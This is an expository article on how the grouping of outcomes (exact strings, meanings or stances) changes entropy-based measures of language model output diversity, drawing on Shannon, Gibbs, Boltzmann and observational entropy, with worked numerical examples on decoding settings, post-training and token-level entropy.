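# How the grouping of outcomes changes entropy measures of language model diversity

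## Language model sampling, entropy and the idea of grouping outcomes

Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution spreads over its possible outcomes. It is zero when one outcome is certain and rises as probability spreads more evenly over more outcomes. Physicists developed the idea in the nineteenth century to explain the behaviour of heat and gases, and Claude Shannon gave it a general form in 1948 for the study of communication. Researchers now apply Shannon's formula to large language models to measure how varied their output is.

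The measured entropy of a language model's output depends on which outcomes the researcher counts as different. Two replies may differ by a comma, by their whole wording or by the answer they give. All of these differences affect entropy over exact texts, but only the last affects entropy over answers, so the same model can have high entropy by the first measure and low entropy by the second.

### How a language model produces text

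A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and other short fragments. Its vocabulary is a fixed list, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on randomness in AI systems, describes text generation as a loop. The model uses the prompt and any text it has produced so far to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. A decoding procedure then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model computes new scores for the next position.

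Their worked example is a customer-support system with only four possible next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. Their scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 become probabilities of about 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it would look up the order every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to these probabilities, so it would look up the order in about 64 runs out of 100.

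The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019, *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*). If the first token of a two-token reply has probability 0.6, and the second has probability 0.5 given the first, the reply has probability 0.3. A prompt therefore defines a probability distribution over complete strings, even though the model computes only one position at a time. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ strings of just twenty tokens. The distribution is too large to write out in full, so researchers mostly study it by drawing samples.

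Users can alter the distribution without changing the model. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, lists *temperature* among the most common techniques. This technique divides every score by a number T before the softmax. A value below 1 concentrates probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a value above 1 flattens the distribution. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

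*Top-p sampling*, also called nucleus sampling, ranks tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and rescales those probabilities to sum to one. Holtzman and colleagues proposed it after finding that GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, got stuck in loops when they searched for the most probable continuation and produced incoherent text when they sampled from the full distribution. They blamed the incoherence on tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together are sampled too often.

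### Shannon entropy and the effective number

For outcomes with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, defined the entropy as

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ)

−log p is small for a common outcome and large for a rare one, so H is the average rarity of an outcome on a logarithmic scale. The base of the logarithm only sets the unit. Base 2 gives bits, and base *e* gives what Shannon called natural units, now usually called nats. One bit is about 0.693 nats.

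A fair coin has two outcomes of probability 1/2, and its entropy is 1 bit. A fair four-sided die has an entropy of 2 bits, or 1.386 nats, the maximum for any distribution over four outcomes. Loading the die so that its faces have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 lowers the entropy to 1.75 bits. This is the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the face when asking about the most likely face first, then the next most likely, and so on. For the fair die, the best strategy always takes two questions.

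Percentage changes in entropy are hard to interpret because entropy is a logarithm, so many ecologists prefer the *effective number*, the exponential of the entropy. It is the number of equally likely outcomes that would have the same entropy. The fair coin has an effective number of 2, the fair die 4 and the loaded die about 3.36, whichever unit the entropy was in. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a monograph by the mathematician Tom Leinster, gives the example of a plague that wipes out 90% of a million equally common species. Shannon entropy falls by only about 17%, while the effective number falls by 90%, from a million to a hundred thousand. A small percentage fall in the entropy of a model's output can likewise mean a large loss of alternatives.

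The table uses the two measures to show how decoding settings affect the customer-support example. The probabilities at the three temperatures come from Hydari and Iqbal. The top-p row and the last two columns follow from the definitions above.

| Setting | Look up | Escalate | Ask | Deny | Entropy (bits) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.69 | 1.6 |
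| T = 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 1.39 | 2.6 |
| T = 1, top-p 0.95 | 0.649 | 0.206 | 0.145 | 0 | 1.28 | 2.4 |
| T = 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 1.78 | 3.4 |

Every row uses the same model, yet the effective number of next tokens more than doubles from the lowest temperature to the highest. Comparing the diversity of two models therefore means little unless their sampling settings match. For this reason, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled every model in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* at T = 0.6 and top-p 0.95, although the recommended temperature for one of them was 1.0.

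Shannon's formula works on any list of probabilities, so whoever uses it must choose which outcomes to list. The choice was easy for Shannon because a telegraph system has to deliver the exact message, whatever it means. He wrote that "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". People who study the variety of a language model's replies, however, often care about what the replies mean.

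### Microstates, macrostates and grouping

In physics, a *microstate* is an outcome at the finest level of detail in use. For a gas, it consists of the position and momentum of every molecule (*Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2023). A *macrostate* describes the gas by properties measurable at human scale, such as volume and temperature. Many microstates share one macrostate. For example, if two identical molecules swap positions and momenta, the microstate changes but the macrostate does not. Each microstate belongs to exactly one macrostate, so the macrostates divide the full set of microstates into non-overlapping groups.

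*Grouping*, which physicists call coarse-graining, is a rule for dividing outcomes into sets. Coin tosses are a standard teaching example, used in *Probability*, a chapter of an open textbook from the University of Massachusetts. If a fair coin is tossed four times and each microstate is an exact sequence of heads (H) and tails (T), there are sixteen equally likely microstates. One way to group them is by the number of heads.

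| Macrostate | Microstates | How many |
|---|---|---|
| 0 heads | TTTT | 1 |
| 1 head | HTTT, THTT, TTHT, TTTH | 4 |
| 2 heads | HHTT, HTHT, HTTH, THHT, THTH, TTHH | 6 |
| 3 heads | HHHT, HHTH, HTHH, THHH | 4 |
| 4 heads | HHHH | 1 |

The entropy of four fair coin tosses depends on how the outcomes are grouped. It is 4 bits over the sixteen sequences. It is about 2.03 bits over the five possible head counts, an effective number of about 4.1, because there are fewer counts than sequences and the counts are not equally likely. Someone interested only in the first toss could group the sequences into two classes of eight, which gives an entropy of 1 bit.

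For a language model, the microstate is usually the exact output string, and a macrostate might be all strings that give the same final answer. The parallel with physics is partly mathematical. Shannon pointed out that H has the form of an entropy already used in statistical mechanics, where each probability belongs to one cell of the space of possible physical states. But physicists use more than one entropy. Ludwig Boltzmann's entropy is a property of a single macrostate and grows with the number of microstates in it, whereas J. Willard Gibbs's, like Shannon's, is a property of a whole distribution.

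Text also has no obvious short list of properties that everyone agrees to track, comparable to temperature and volume in physics. *Beyond One Output* (2026), a study of how people inspect and compare model outputs, concludes that acceptable variation depends on which aspects of the output matter in context. For example, a change of phrasing may be irrelevant to someone checking facts but essential to someone writing a poem.

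### Training stages and reasons for measuring diversity

Much of the interest in entropy comes from a suspicion that training narrows what models produce. Developers begin by training a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and the result is the *base model*. Everything after that is post-training, and three methods matter here:

- *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses, which people or other models have written.
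- *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one.
- *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) has the model produce its own responses, scores them with an automatic check such as a comparison with the known answer, and makes high-scoring behaviour more probable.

Developers often apply them in that order. Karouzos and colleagues studied Olmo 3, an openly released family of models. Two lines of models in the family go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, while a third goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older method related to RLVR, takes its rewards from human judgements, usually through a second model that predicts them.

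Researchers track diversity during reinforcement learning because the method depends on exploration. The automatic check can only reward solutions that the model has produced. If nearly all samples follow one approach, a better approach with a tiny probability may never come up, in which case training cannot reinforce it. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, list diversity collapse and entropy among the problems of this kind of training. They also describe the usual mathematical set-up, in which the model's action at each step is to choose the next token. The entropy of the next-token distribution is therefore a natural quantity to monitor, and a sharp fall in it is called entropy collapse.

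Diversity also matters after training, because many applications sample a model repeatedly and then choose among the results or take a vote, which brings no gain if the samples are all the same. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, the base model that Karouzos and colleagues tested solved 56% of problems in a single attempt. With sixteen samples per problem, every model they tested produced at least one correct answer on 94% to 97% of the problems.

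In creative work and on contested questions, people may want variety for its own sake. Participants in *Beyond One Output* routinely sampled five to ten replies to gauge the range. Some wanted several directions for a story, and one wondered whether a request for a picture of a man would always produce a white man with short hair. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Xu and Zhang (2026) treat output diversity as a foundation of creativity and pluralism, meaning the representation of more than one point of view.

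Spread can also be a warning sign. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured it to find *confabulations*, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. A model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may correctly name the protein variant KRAS G12C in one sample and wrongly name KRAS G12D in another. Low entropy is desirable here, provided it is measured over answers, because harmless changes of wording would otherwise be flagged too.

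### Which outcomes were counted?

The entropy of a language model's replies depends on how the replies are grouped into outcomes. Suppose a user asks a model many times for the capital of France. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, the replies include "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris". The strings differ but all mean the same thing, so the entropy over strings is positive and the entropy over meanings is zero. If further training makes the model reply only "Paris", the entropy over strings also falls to zero, while the entropy over meanings does not change. This loss of variety matters to an editor who wants a choice of phrasings, but not to a user who only wants to know the capital.

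Training could also have the opposite effect on a harder question. It might teach the model one fixed sentence pattern for its replies, which would remove most of the variety in wording, while the name given as the answer still varied from sample to sample.

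## How grouping changes entropy in the formulas of Shannon, Gibbs and Boltzmann

Training can reduce the number of meanings in a language model's replies while increasing the number of wordings. The effect on each entropy is easy to calculate in a small example with round numbers.

Suppose people ask a model whether their town should close its main street to cars. Assume a reply can have only four meanings, each with eight possible wordings, which makes 32 possible strings. Two of the meanings support the closure and two oppose it, which makes two stances.

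| Stance | Meaning | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | The air would be cleaner | probability 1/4, two wordings in use | probability 1/2, eight wordings in use |
| For | Walking would be safer | probability 1/4, two wordings in use | probability 0 |
| Against | Shops would lose trade | probability 1/4, two wordings in use | probability 1/2, eight wordings in use |
| Against | Side streets would fill up | probability 1/4, two wordings in use | probability 0 |

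The wordings in use for each meaning are equally likely. Before training, eight strings therefore have probability 1/8 each and the other 24 never appear, so the string entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. After training, sixteen strings have probability 1/16 each, and the string entropy is 4 bits. Meaning entropy, however, falls from 2 bits over four equally likely meanings to 1 bit over two. Stance entropy is 1 bit before and after training, because half the replies support the closure and half oppose it.

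Three researchers could apply Shannon's formula correctly to the same model and disagree about how training changed its diversity. One who counted strings would report that the effective number doubled from 8 to 16, one who counted meanings would report that it halved from 4 to 2, and one who counted stances would find no change.

### The chain rule for grouped outcomes

Write X for the string and M for its meaning, and assume that the string settles the meaning, so that M is a function of X. The probability of a string x is then the probability of its meaning m multiplied by the probability of that wording given the meaning:

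p(x) = p(m) × p(x|m)

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns the product into a sum:

−log p(x) = −log p(m) − log p(x|m)

Averaging every term over the strings, with each string weighted by its probability, gives the *chain rule*:

H(X) = H(M) + H(X|M)

The left side is the string entropy. H(M) is the meaning entropy, since the probabilities of all the strings with meaning m add up to p(m). H(X|M) is the within-meaning entropy, which is the average entropy of the wordings for each meaning, weighted by p(m).

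By the chain rule, the entropy of the strings is the entropy of the meanings plus the average entropy of the wordings within each meaning. Before training, there are four equally likely meanings with two equally likely wordings each, so the total is 2 + 1 = 3 bits. After training, there are two equally likely meanings with eight equally likely wordings each, so the total is 1 + 3 = 4 bits. Effective numbers multiply instead of adding, which gives 4 × 2 = 8 strings before training and 2 × 8 = 16 after.

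The same argument works one level up. If S is the stance, then

H(X) = H(S) + H(M|S) + H(X|M)

The middle term measures the variety of reasons within a stance. The three terms are 1 + 1 + 1 before training and 1 + 0 + 3 afterwards. The middle term falls to 0 because each side of the argument has only one reason left.

Shannon built this additive property into his definition of entropy. Carcassi, Aidala and Barbour (2021), in *Variability as a better characterization of Shannon entropy*, restate his three requirements. The measure must change continuously with the probabilities, it must grow with the number of outcomes when all are equally likely, and it must add up correctly when someone splits a class into finer ones. They illustrate the last requirement with the animals of the Galápagos islands. If a biologist first sorts the animals into mammals, birds and reptiles and then sorts the mammals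 by species, the total must equal the entropy over the three classes plus the entropy over mammal species, multiplied by the fraction of animals that are mammals. Shannon proved that only −Σ p log p meets all three requirements, apart from the choice of unit. (Σ means "add up over all outcomes".)

Since no entropy over separate outcomes is negative, H(X|M) is at least zero, and the chain rule gives

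H(M) ≤ H(X)

Merging outcomes therefore never raises the entropy, and it leaves the entropy unchanged only if the model uses only one wording for each meaning it expresses.

*A Mathematical Theory of Semantic Communication* (Niu and Zhang, 2024) proves the same inequality for communication in which the receiver needs the meaning of a message but not its exact form. It treats each meaning as a set of synonymous messages. In its numerical example, six messages have probabilities 0.3, 0.15, 0.15, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and an entropy of 2.471 bits. Merging the second with the third and the fifth with the sixth leaves four meanings with probabilities 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and an entropy of 1.971 bits. By the chain rule, the entropy falls by 0.5 bits because the merged pairs have a total probability of 0.5 and the choice between two equally likely messages has an entropy of 1 bit.

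The inequality can fail if a string has more than one meaning. If a model always replies "I saw her duck", its string entropy is zero. But if half the readers picture a bird and half picture someone ducking, the entropy over readings is 1 bit. Niu and Zhang set ambiguity aside because they consider it secondary and think further exchanges can clear it up.

The chain rule also requires outcomes to be grouped the same way in both terms. For a reply of two sentences, the entropy over pairs of meanings equals the entropy of the first sentence's meaning plus the entropy of the second's meaning given the first's meaning. Conditioning on the first sentence's exact wording instead can make the total too low, because the wording can hold extra clues about the second sentence's meaning. Niu and Zhang give a table of joint probabilities for which the entropy over pairs of meanings is 2.71 bits, while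 the mismatched sum is only 2.45 bits.

### Boltzmann entropy belongs to a state and Gibbs entropy to a distribution

Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics*, write Boltzmann's entropy as *k* log *W*, where *k* sets the unit and *W* is the volume of the system's macrostate. The macrostate is the set of all microstates that look the same, at human scale, as the one the system is in. The formula involves no probabilities. When the microstates are separate items such as strings, *W* is the number of them in the macrostate.

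If each meaning in the example is a macrostate and its eight wordings are the microstates, the Boltzmann entropy of every meaning is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Training changes how often the model uses each wording but not how many wordings are possible, so the entropy stays at 3 bits, even for the two meanings that the model no longer produces. A single reply has the Boltzmann entropy of its macrostate, which is also 3 bits.

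Gibbs's entropy is minus the sum of p log p over all microstates, where p is the probability of each microstate. The sum becomes an integral when positions and momenta vary continuously. For text, Gibbs's entropy is the string entropy, which rises from 3 bits to 4 in the example. It is defined for a probability distribution over replies, so a single reply has no Gibbs entropy.

Goldstein and colleagues see a difficulty for physics because a classical gas has no probability distribution of its own. It is always in one exact microstate, whether or not anyone knows which. Physicists have to supply a distribution, and they disagree about whether it should describe an observer's ignorance or the spread of results over many preparations of the gas. A language model's distribution is explicit because the model, prompt and decoding settings determine it, so the researcher only has to supply the grouping.

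Boltzmann's entropy also requires a grouping, and Goldstein and colleagues concede that "looking macroscopically the same" has no unique precise definition. They argue that the choice matters less as the number of particles grows. They also discuss letting one microstate belong partly to several macrostates, which would suit the ambiguous sentence about the duck.

In classical physics, positions and momenta are continuous, so even the finest level of description needs a convention for the size of a microstate. Šafránek, Aguirre and Deutsch (2020), in *Classical dynamical coarse-grained entropy and comparison with the quantum version*, use Planck's constant to set this size. Carcassi and colleagues point out that a uniform distribution over half a unit has an entropy of −1 bit, so the value depends on the unit. Strings are discrete, so their entropy cannot be negative.

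### When Boltzmann and Gibbs entropy agree

The two entropies are equal when a distribution spreads evenly over all the microstates of one macrostate and no others. Each of the *W* microstates then has probability 1/*W*, and −Σ p log p equals log *W*. The wordings of "the air would be cleaner" meet this condition after training. All eight are equally likely, so their entropy is 3 bits. Before training, the model used only two of them, equally often, so their entropy was 1 bit.

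The Gibbs and Boltzmann entropies also nearly agree for a large system in thermal equilibrium. According to Goldstein and colleagues, the equilibrium macrostate usually takes up more than 99.99% of the volume available at a given energy. The Gibbs entropy of an even distribution over the whole available volume is the logarithm of that volume, and the Boltzmann entropy of the equilibrium macrostate is the logarithm of the slightly smaller volume it takes up.

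Because Boltzmann entropy is the logarithm of the number of sequences in a class, the largest class can have nearly the same entropy as the full distribution without containing most of the sequences. With 1,000 coin tosses grouped by the number of heads, the class with exactly 500 heads contains only about 2.5% of the sequences, but its Boltzmann entropy is 994.7 bits, against 1,000 bits for the even distribution over all sequences. The agreement is much weaker for four tosses, where the largest class has a Boltzmann entropy of log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits, against 4 bits for the full distribution.

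Carcassi and colleagues derive the general rule. A sequence of N items with N₁ of the first type, N₂ of the second and so on has

W = N! / (N₁! × N₂! × …)

possible orderings. (N! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to N.) When N is large, log W is approximately N times the Shannon entropy of the fractions N₁/N, N₂/N and so on. Counting arrangements thus leads back to −Σ p log p, which is why Boltzmann's and Gibbs's formulas look so alike.

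The resemblance has caused confusion. Boltzmann used a formula of the form −Σ p log p for a dilute gas, where p is the fraction of molecules with roughly a given position and velocity. These fractions describe one actual gas, as Goldstein and colleagues stress, whereas Gibbs's probabilities range over many possible states of the whole gas.

Boltzmann and Gibbs entropy differ away from equilibrium. Šafránek and colleagues consider four particles that start in the left half of a box and then spread out. The macrostate with two particles on each side has six times the volume of the one with all four on the left, just as four coin tosses can give two heads in six ways but no heads in only one. Boltzmann entropy therefore rises by log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. Gibbs entropy does not change. The laws of mechanics take each microstate to another of equal volume, so the same probabilities end up attached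 to different microstates. Physicists still disagree about which one is the thermodynamic entropy.

Text behaves in the same way if probability moves between strings without becoming more spread out or more concentrated. Before training, the model in the example has eight equally likely strings, two for each meaning. If training replaced them with eight equally likely wordings of a single meaning, string entropy would stay at 3 bits while meaning entropy fell from 2 bits to zero.

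Boltzmann entropy can behave differently depending on how microstates are grouped. Strasberg and Winter (2021), in *First and Second Law of Quantum Thermodynamics*, imagine a gas that leaks through a small hole into the empty half of a box. If the macrostates record only the total energy, the entropy jumps as soon as the hole opens, before much gas has moved, because microstates with particles on the far side are now available. Šafránek and colleagues instead group microstates by both energy and the number of particles in each region. In their simulation, 64 particles start in one quarter of a box, and as they spread through the rest, the entropy rises from roughly the equilibrium value for the quarter to roughly that for the whole box.

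### Observational entropy

*Observational entropy* combines the entropy over macrostates with the Boltzmann entropy inside them. Šafránek, Aguirre and colleagues (2021), in *A brief introduction to observational entropy*, derive it by imagining an observer who can tell which macrostate a system is in but cannot distinguish the microstates within it. Suppose macrostate m has probability p(m) and contains |m| microstates. The observer has no reason to favour any of them, so each gets probability p(m)/|m|. The entropy of this evened-out distribution is

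H_obs = −Σ p(m) log (p(m)/|m|)

The logarithm of a quotient splits into two parts, which gives

H_obs = H(M) + Σ p(m) log |m|

The first term is the uncertainty about the macrostate. The second is the average Boltzmann entropy, which is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the macrostate. In the street-closure example, grouping by meaning gives 2 + 3 = 5 bits before training and 1 + 3 = 4 bits after.

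Strasberg and Winter trace versions of the formula back to Gibbs, the physicist Hendrik Lorentz and the Ehrenfests. John von Neumann introduced a quantum version in 1929, but the formula's name is recent. *Quantum stochastic thermodynamics of macroscopic systems* (2026) uses the same split into a Shannon/Gibbs part and a Boltzmann part. If every macrostate has only one microstate, the Boltzmann part is zero, leaving the fine-grained entropy.

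At the other extreme, the system's exact state is certain, as it would be if greedy decoding made the model give the same string every time. String entropy and meaning entropy would both be zero, but observational entropy at the meaning level would be 3 bits, the Boltzmann entropy of that string's meaning. Observational entropy is therefore a poor measure of output diversity on its own, because it can be high even for a model whose output never varies.

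Goldstein and colleagues object that an average of Boltzmann entropies is not the entropy of any actual system. This makes no difference in the example, where every meaning has eight wordings and therefore the same entropy. But if a model produced two meanings equally often, one with 2 wordings and the other with 512, their Boltzmann entropies would be 1 bit and 9 bits, and the average of 5 bits would match neither.

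### String entropy lies between meaning entropy and observational entropy

For any grouping in which each string belongs to exactly one class,

H(M) ≤ H(X) ≤ H_obs

The chain rule has already proved the first inequality. The second needs one more quantity, the *relative entropy* between two distributions p and q over the same outcomes:

D(p‖q) = Σ p log (p/q)

Relative entropy is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. The proof rests on the fact that the natural logarithm of any positive number t is at most t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = q/p and averaging over p gives

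−D(p‖q) = Σ p ln (q/p) ≤ Σ (q − p)

where the sums run over the outcomes with positive p. Over these outcomes p adds up to 1 and q to at most 1, so the right side cannot exceed zero. D is therefore never negative.

Now subtract the chain rule from the formula for observational entropy. The meaning entropy H(M) appears in both and cancels, which leaves

H_obs − H(X) = Σ p(m) × [log |m| − H(X|M=m)]

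H(X|M=m) is the entropy of the wordings of one meaning m. The bracket is the relative entropy D between the model's distribution over those wordings and the even distribution, which gives each wording probability 1/|m|. This follows from the definition of D, because setting q = 1/|m| turns the sum into log |m| minus the entropy of the wordings. Relative entropy is never negative, so every bracket is at least zero, and so is the whole gap.

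The gap is zero only when the model uses all the wordings of each meaning equally often. In the example, the gap is 5 − 3 = 2 bits before training, when the model uses two of the eight wordings for each meaning, and 4 − 4 = 0 bits after training. Strasberg and Winter prove the quantum version, where the gap can contain a second non-negative term, absent for ordinary probabilities, because measuring a quantum system may disturb it.

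*Observational entropy, coarse-grained states, and the Petz recovery map* (Buscemi, Schindler and Šafránek, 2022) interprets the evened-out distribution as the best Bayesian estimate available to someone who knows only how often each macrostate occurs. The gap then measures how far this estimate is from the true distribution.

Its size has a practical meaning in data compression. Suppose an engineer designs a binary code for the replies, knowing how often the model gives each meaning but nothing about its choice of words. Before training, all 32 strings look equally likely to the engineer, so the code uses 5 bits per reply. Only eight strings actually occur, so 3 bits would be enough and the code wastes 2. After training, the engineer allows for sixteen strings and uses 4 bits per reply, none of which are wasted.

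The observational entropy of the example cannot exceed log₂ 32 = 5 bits, because it is the entropy of a distribution over 32 strings. *Unification of observational entropy with maximum entropy principles* (Schindler, Strasberg and colleagues, 2025) writes several entropies as a maximum minus a relative entropy to the even distribution. In this form, the string entropy of the example is 5 − 2 = 3 bits before training and 5 − 1 = 4 bits after it. The observational entropy is 5 − 0 = 5 bits before training and 5 − 1 = 4 bits after it.

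They also question the assumption behind the maximum, that all microstates are equally likely to begin with. They allow a different starting distribution to represent known constraints, such as a fixed average energy, and measure each macrostate's size with those weights. Equal weights are doubtful for text as well. A count of every possible string with a given meaning would include clumsy and misspelt wordings that no model is likely to produce, and each would add as much to |m| as a natural one.

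### Why coarse-graining raises one entropy and lowers the other

Physicists often say that coarse-graining raises entropy. Buscemi and colleagues quote von Neumann, who wrote that an observer limited to macroscopic measurements finds different values, "greater ones, as the observer is now less skilful". But Niu and Zhang conclude that grouping messages by meaning lowers entropy or leaves it unchanged. Both statements are correct because they are about different quantities.

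By the chain rule, string entropy is the meaning entropy plus the average entropy of the wordings within each meaning. Grouping text by meaning drops the second term, as if each meaning had only one wording. The coarse-grained entropy used in physics replaces it with the average of log |m|, where |m| is the number of microstates in class m. This is the term's largest possible value, reached when all microstates in each class are equally likely. The actual within-meaning entropy lies between zero and this maximum.

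The two operations differ in how many outcomes they leave. Merging eight wordings into one meaning reduces the number of outcomes and cannot raise the entropy. Goldstein and colleagues describe the physicist's operation as replacing the probability at each point with its average over the surrounding macrostate. This keeps all the microstates and makes the distribution over them flatter.

The table applies both calculations to the example at four levels of grouping.

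| Grouping | Entropy over classes, before → after (bits) | Observational entropy, before → after (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 32 strings separate | 3 → 4 | 3 → 4 |
| Four meanings | 2 → 1 | 5 → 4 |
| Two stances | 1 → 1 | 5 → 5 |
| All strings in one class | 0 → 0 | 5 → 5 |

The two entropies are equal when every string is its own class. As the classes get larger, the entropy over classes falls to zero and observational entropy rises to its maximum. Šafránek and colleagues prove in their 2020 paper that a finer grouping never raises observational entropy, and the chain rule implies that a finer grouping never lowers the entropy over classes. When all strings are in one class, neither measure can distinguish between models, because each has the same value for every model.

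Physicists use the names for these two quantities inconsistently, so a reader has to check the formula to know which one is meant. The 2021 introduction by Šafránek and colleagues notes that the entropy over macrostates alone is called "entropy of an observable" or "entropy of partition", while some authors call observational entropy "coarse-grained entropy". The 2020 paper reports that some authors use "Gibbs entropy" for the entropy of the energy distribution, and that one source uses it for what others call observational entropy.

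Physicists prefer the version that rises because they want to explain why entropy increases in nature although the Gibbs entropy of an isolated system stays constant. If the distribution is uniform within every macrostate at the start, observational entropy initially equals Gibbs entropy. Since observational entropy can never be less than Gibbs entropy, which stays constant, it cannot fall below its starting value. Goldstein and colleagues call this a trivial consequence of the set-up, since it does not establish whether entropy rises between two later moments. *Thermodynamic Speed Limits in Isolated Quantum Systems* (2026) attributes such increases to information lost in the macroscopic description rather than to microscopic irreversibility.

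No such law applies to training, which changes string entropy directly. The argument therefore has no fixed starting value, and observational entropy can fall, as it does from 5 bits to 4 in the example.

### A rise at one level can go with a fall at another

Write Δ for the value after training minus the value before it. The chain rule holds at both times, so

ΔH(X) = ΔH(M) + ΔH(X|M)

In the example, meaning entropy fell by 1 bit and within-meaning entropy rose by 2 bits, so string entropy rose by 1 bit. Because meaning entropy and within-meaning entropy can change independently, you cannot tell from a rise or fall in string entropy whether either one rose or fell.

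String entropy and meaning entropy can move in opposite directions even if the probability of each wording, given its meaning, stays the same. Suppose a model expresses two meanings equally often, the first always in the same words and the second in eight equally likely wordings. Meaning entropy is 1 bit and string entropy is 2.5 bits. Training then raises the probability of the second meaning to 0.8 without changing how likely each wording is for a given meaning. Meaning entropy falls to 0.72 bits, but string entropy rises to 3.12 bits because the model more often expresses the meaning with eight wordings.

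Likewise, a fall in meaning entropy doesn't determine how stance entropy changes. In the original example, one meaning remained on each side of the argument, and stance entropy stayed at 1 bit. If both remaining meanings had supported the closure, meaning entropy would still have fallen from 2 bits to 1, but stance entropy would have fallen to zero. Stance entropy can also rise while meaning entropy falls. For example, a model might give two reasons for closure with probability 0.45 each and one reason against with probability 0.1. If training leaves one reason on each side, equally likely, meaning entropy falls from 1.37 bits to 1, and stance entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1.

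If string entropy falls far enough, meaning entropy must fall too, because it can never exceed string entropy. In the original example, meaning entropy started at 2 bits, so it would have had to fall if string entropy had dropped from 3 bits to below 2. A rise in string entropy guarantees a rise in meaning entropy only when the wording cannot become more varied. That condition holds after training in the example. The model already uses all eight wordings of each surviving meaning equally, so any further rise in string entropy would have to come from the meanings.

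The second test is of little use for real text. The inequality between string entropy and observational entropy implies that meaning entropy is at least the string entropy minus the average of log |m|, where |m| is the number of possible wordings of meaning m. If each meaning had a million possible wordings, that average would be about 20 bits, and a model with that much string entropy might express only one meaning.

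## What token-level entropy measures

Papers on training language models usually report token-level entropy, the average entropy per generation step, rather than string entropy. String entropy sums the per-step entropies instead of averaging them, so the two measures can rank two models differently when one writes longer outputs.

### From next-token probabilities to one number

The entropy of the next-token distribution at position t is

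H_t = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is the probability that the next token is v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. As Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, point out, H_t belongs to the position and not to the token drawn there. The same word can appear at a low-entropy position in one sentence and a high-entropy position in the next.

The reported number is the average of H_t over all positions in outputs sampled for a set of prompts. An average of 0.5 nats corresponds to an effective number of about 1.65 tokens per position.

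The chain rule connects these position entropies to string entropy. The probability of a string is the product of its token probabilities, so minus its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Averaged over the tokens that the model might draw at position t, that term is H_t. Averaging over whole outputs then gives

H(X) = average over outputs of (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_N)

where N is the length of the output, counting the marker that ends it. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, prove this for outputs of varying length and call the sum *canopy entropy*, because they picture the possible outputs as the leaves of a tree. (The finest level here is the token sequence, which is not quite the same as the text, as explained below.)

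Suppose a model answers a question with "Yes" half the time and then stops. The other half of the time, it writes "No" followed by one of four equally likely reasons, each a single token, and then stops. "Yes" has probability 1/2 and the other four strings have probability 1/8 each, so the string entropy is 2 bits. The first token has an entropy of 1 bit, the reason has 2 bits, and the end marker has 0 bits because the model always stops there. These token entropies sum to 1 bit for a "Yes" output and 3 bits for a "No" output, so their average is 2 bits, the same as the string entropy.

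### Dividing by length

Suppose one model writes 400 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5 nats per token, and another writes 1,000 tokens with an average of 0.3. The first has higher token-level entropy, but the second has higher string entropy (300 nats, compared with 200), so its effective number of strings is about 10⁴³ times as large.

The average token entropy measures how uncertain the model is at a typical step, while the sum reflects how many outputs it could plausibly produce. A model can raise the sum by ending every reply with a paragraph whose wording varies, which is a good reason to divide by length. But a model that learns to explore three approaches before answering also writes more, and the average does not rise just because there are more steps.

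The *branching factor* is the exponential of the entropy per token. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) explains it with a balanced tree in which every node has B branches. After N steps the tree has Bᴺ leaves, and B is the value that makes this equal to the effective number of outputs. The two models above have branching factors of about 1.65 and 1.35, but the second model's tree is 600 levels deeper.

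When outputs differ in length, the average entropy per token depends on how it is computed. Suppose half of a model's outputs have 100 tokens at 0.8 nats each, and the other half have 900 tokens at 0.2 nats each. Averaging within each output and then across outputs gives 0.5 nats. Pooling all the tokens gives 0.26 nats, because 90% of them come from the long outputs. Only the pooled average gives the correct string entropy of 130 nats when multiplied by the mean length of 500 tokens.

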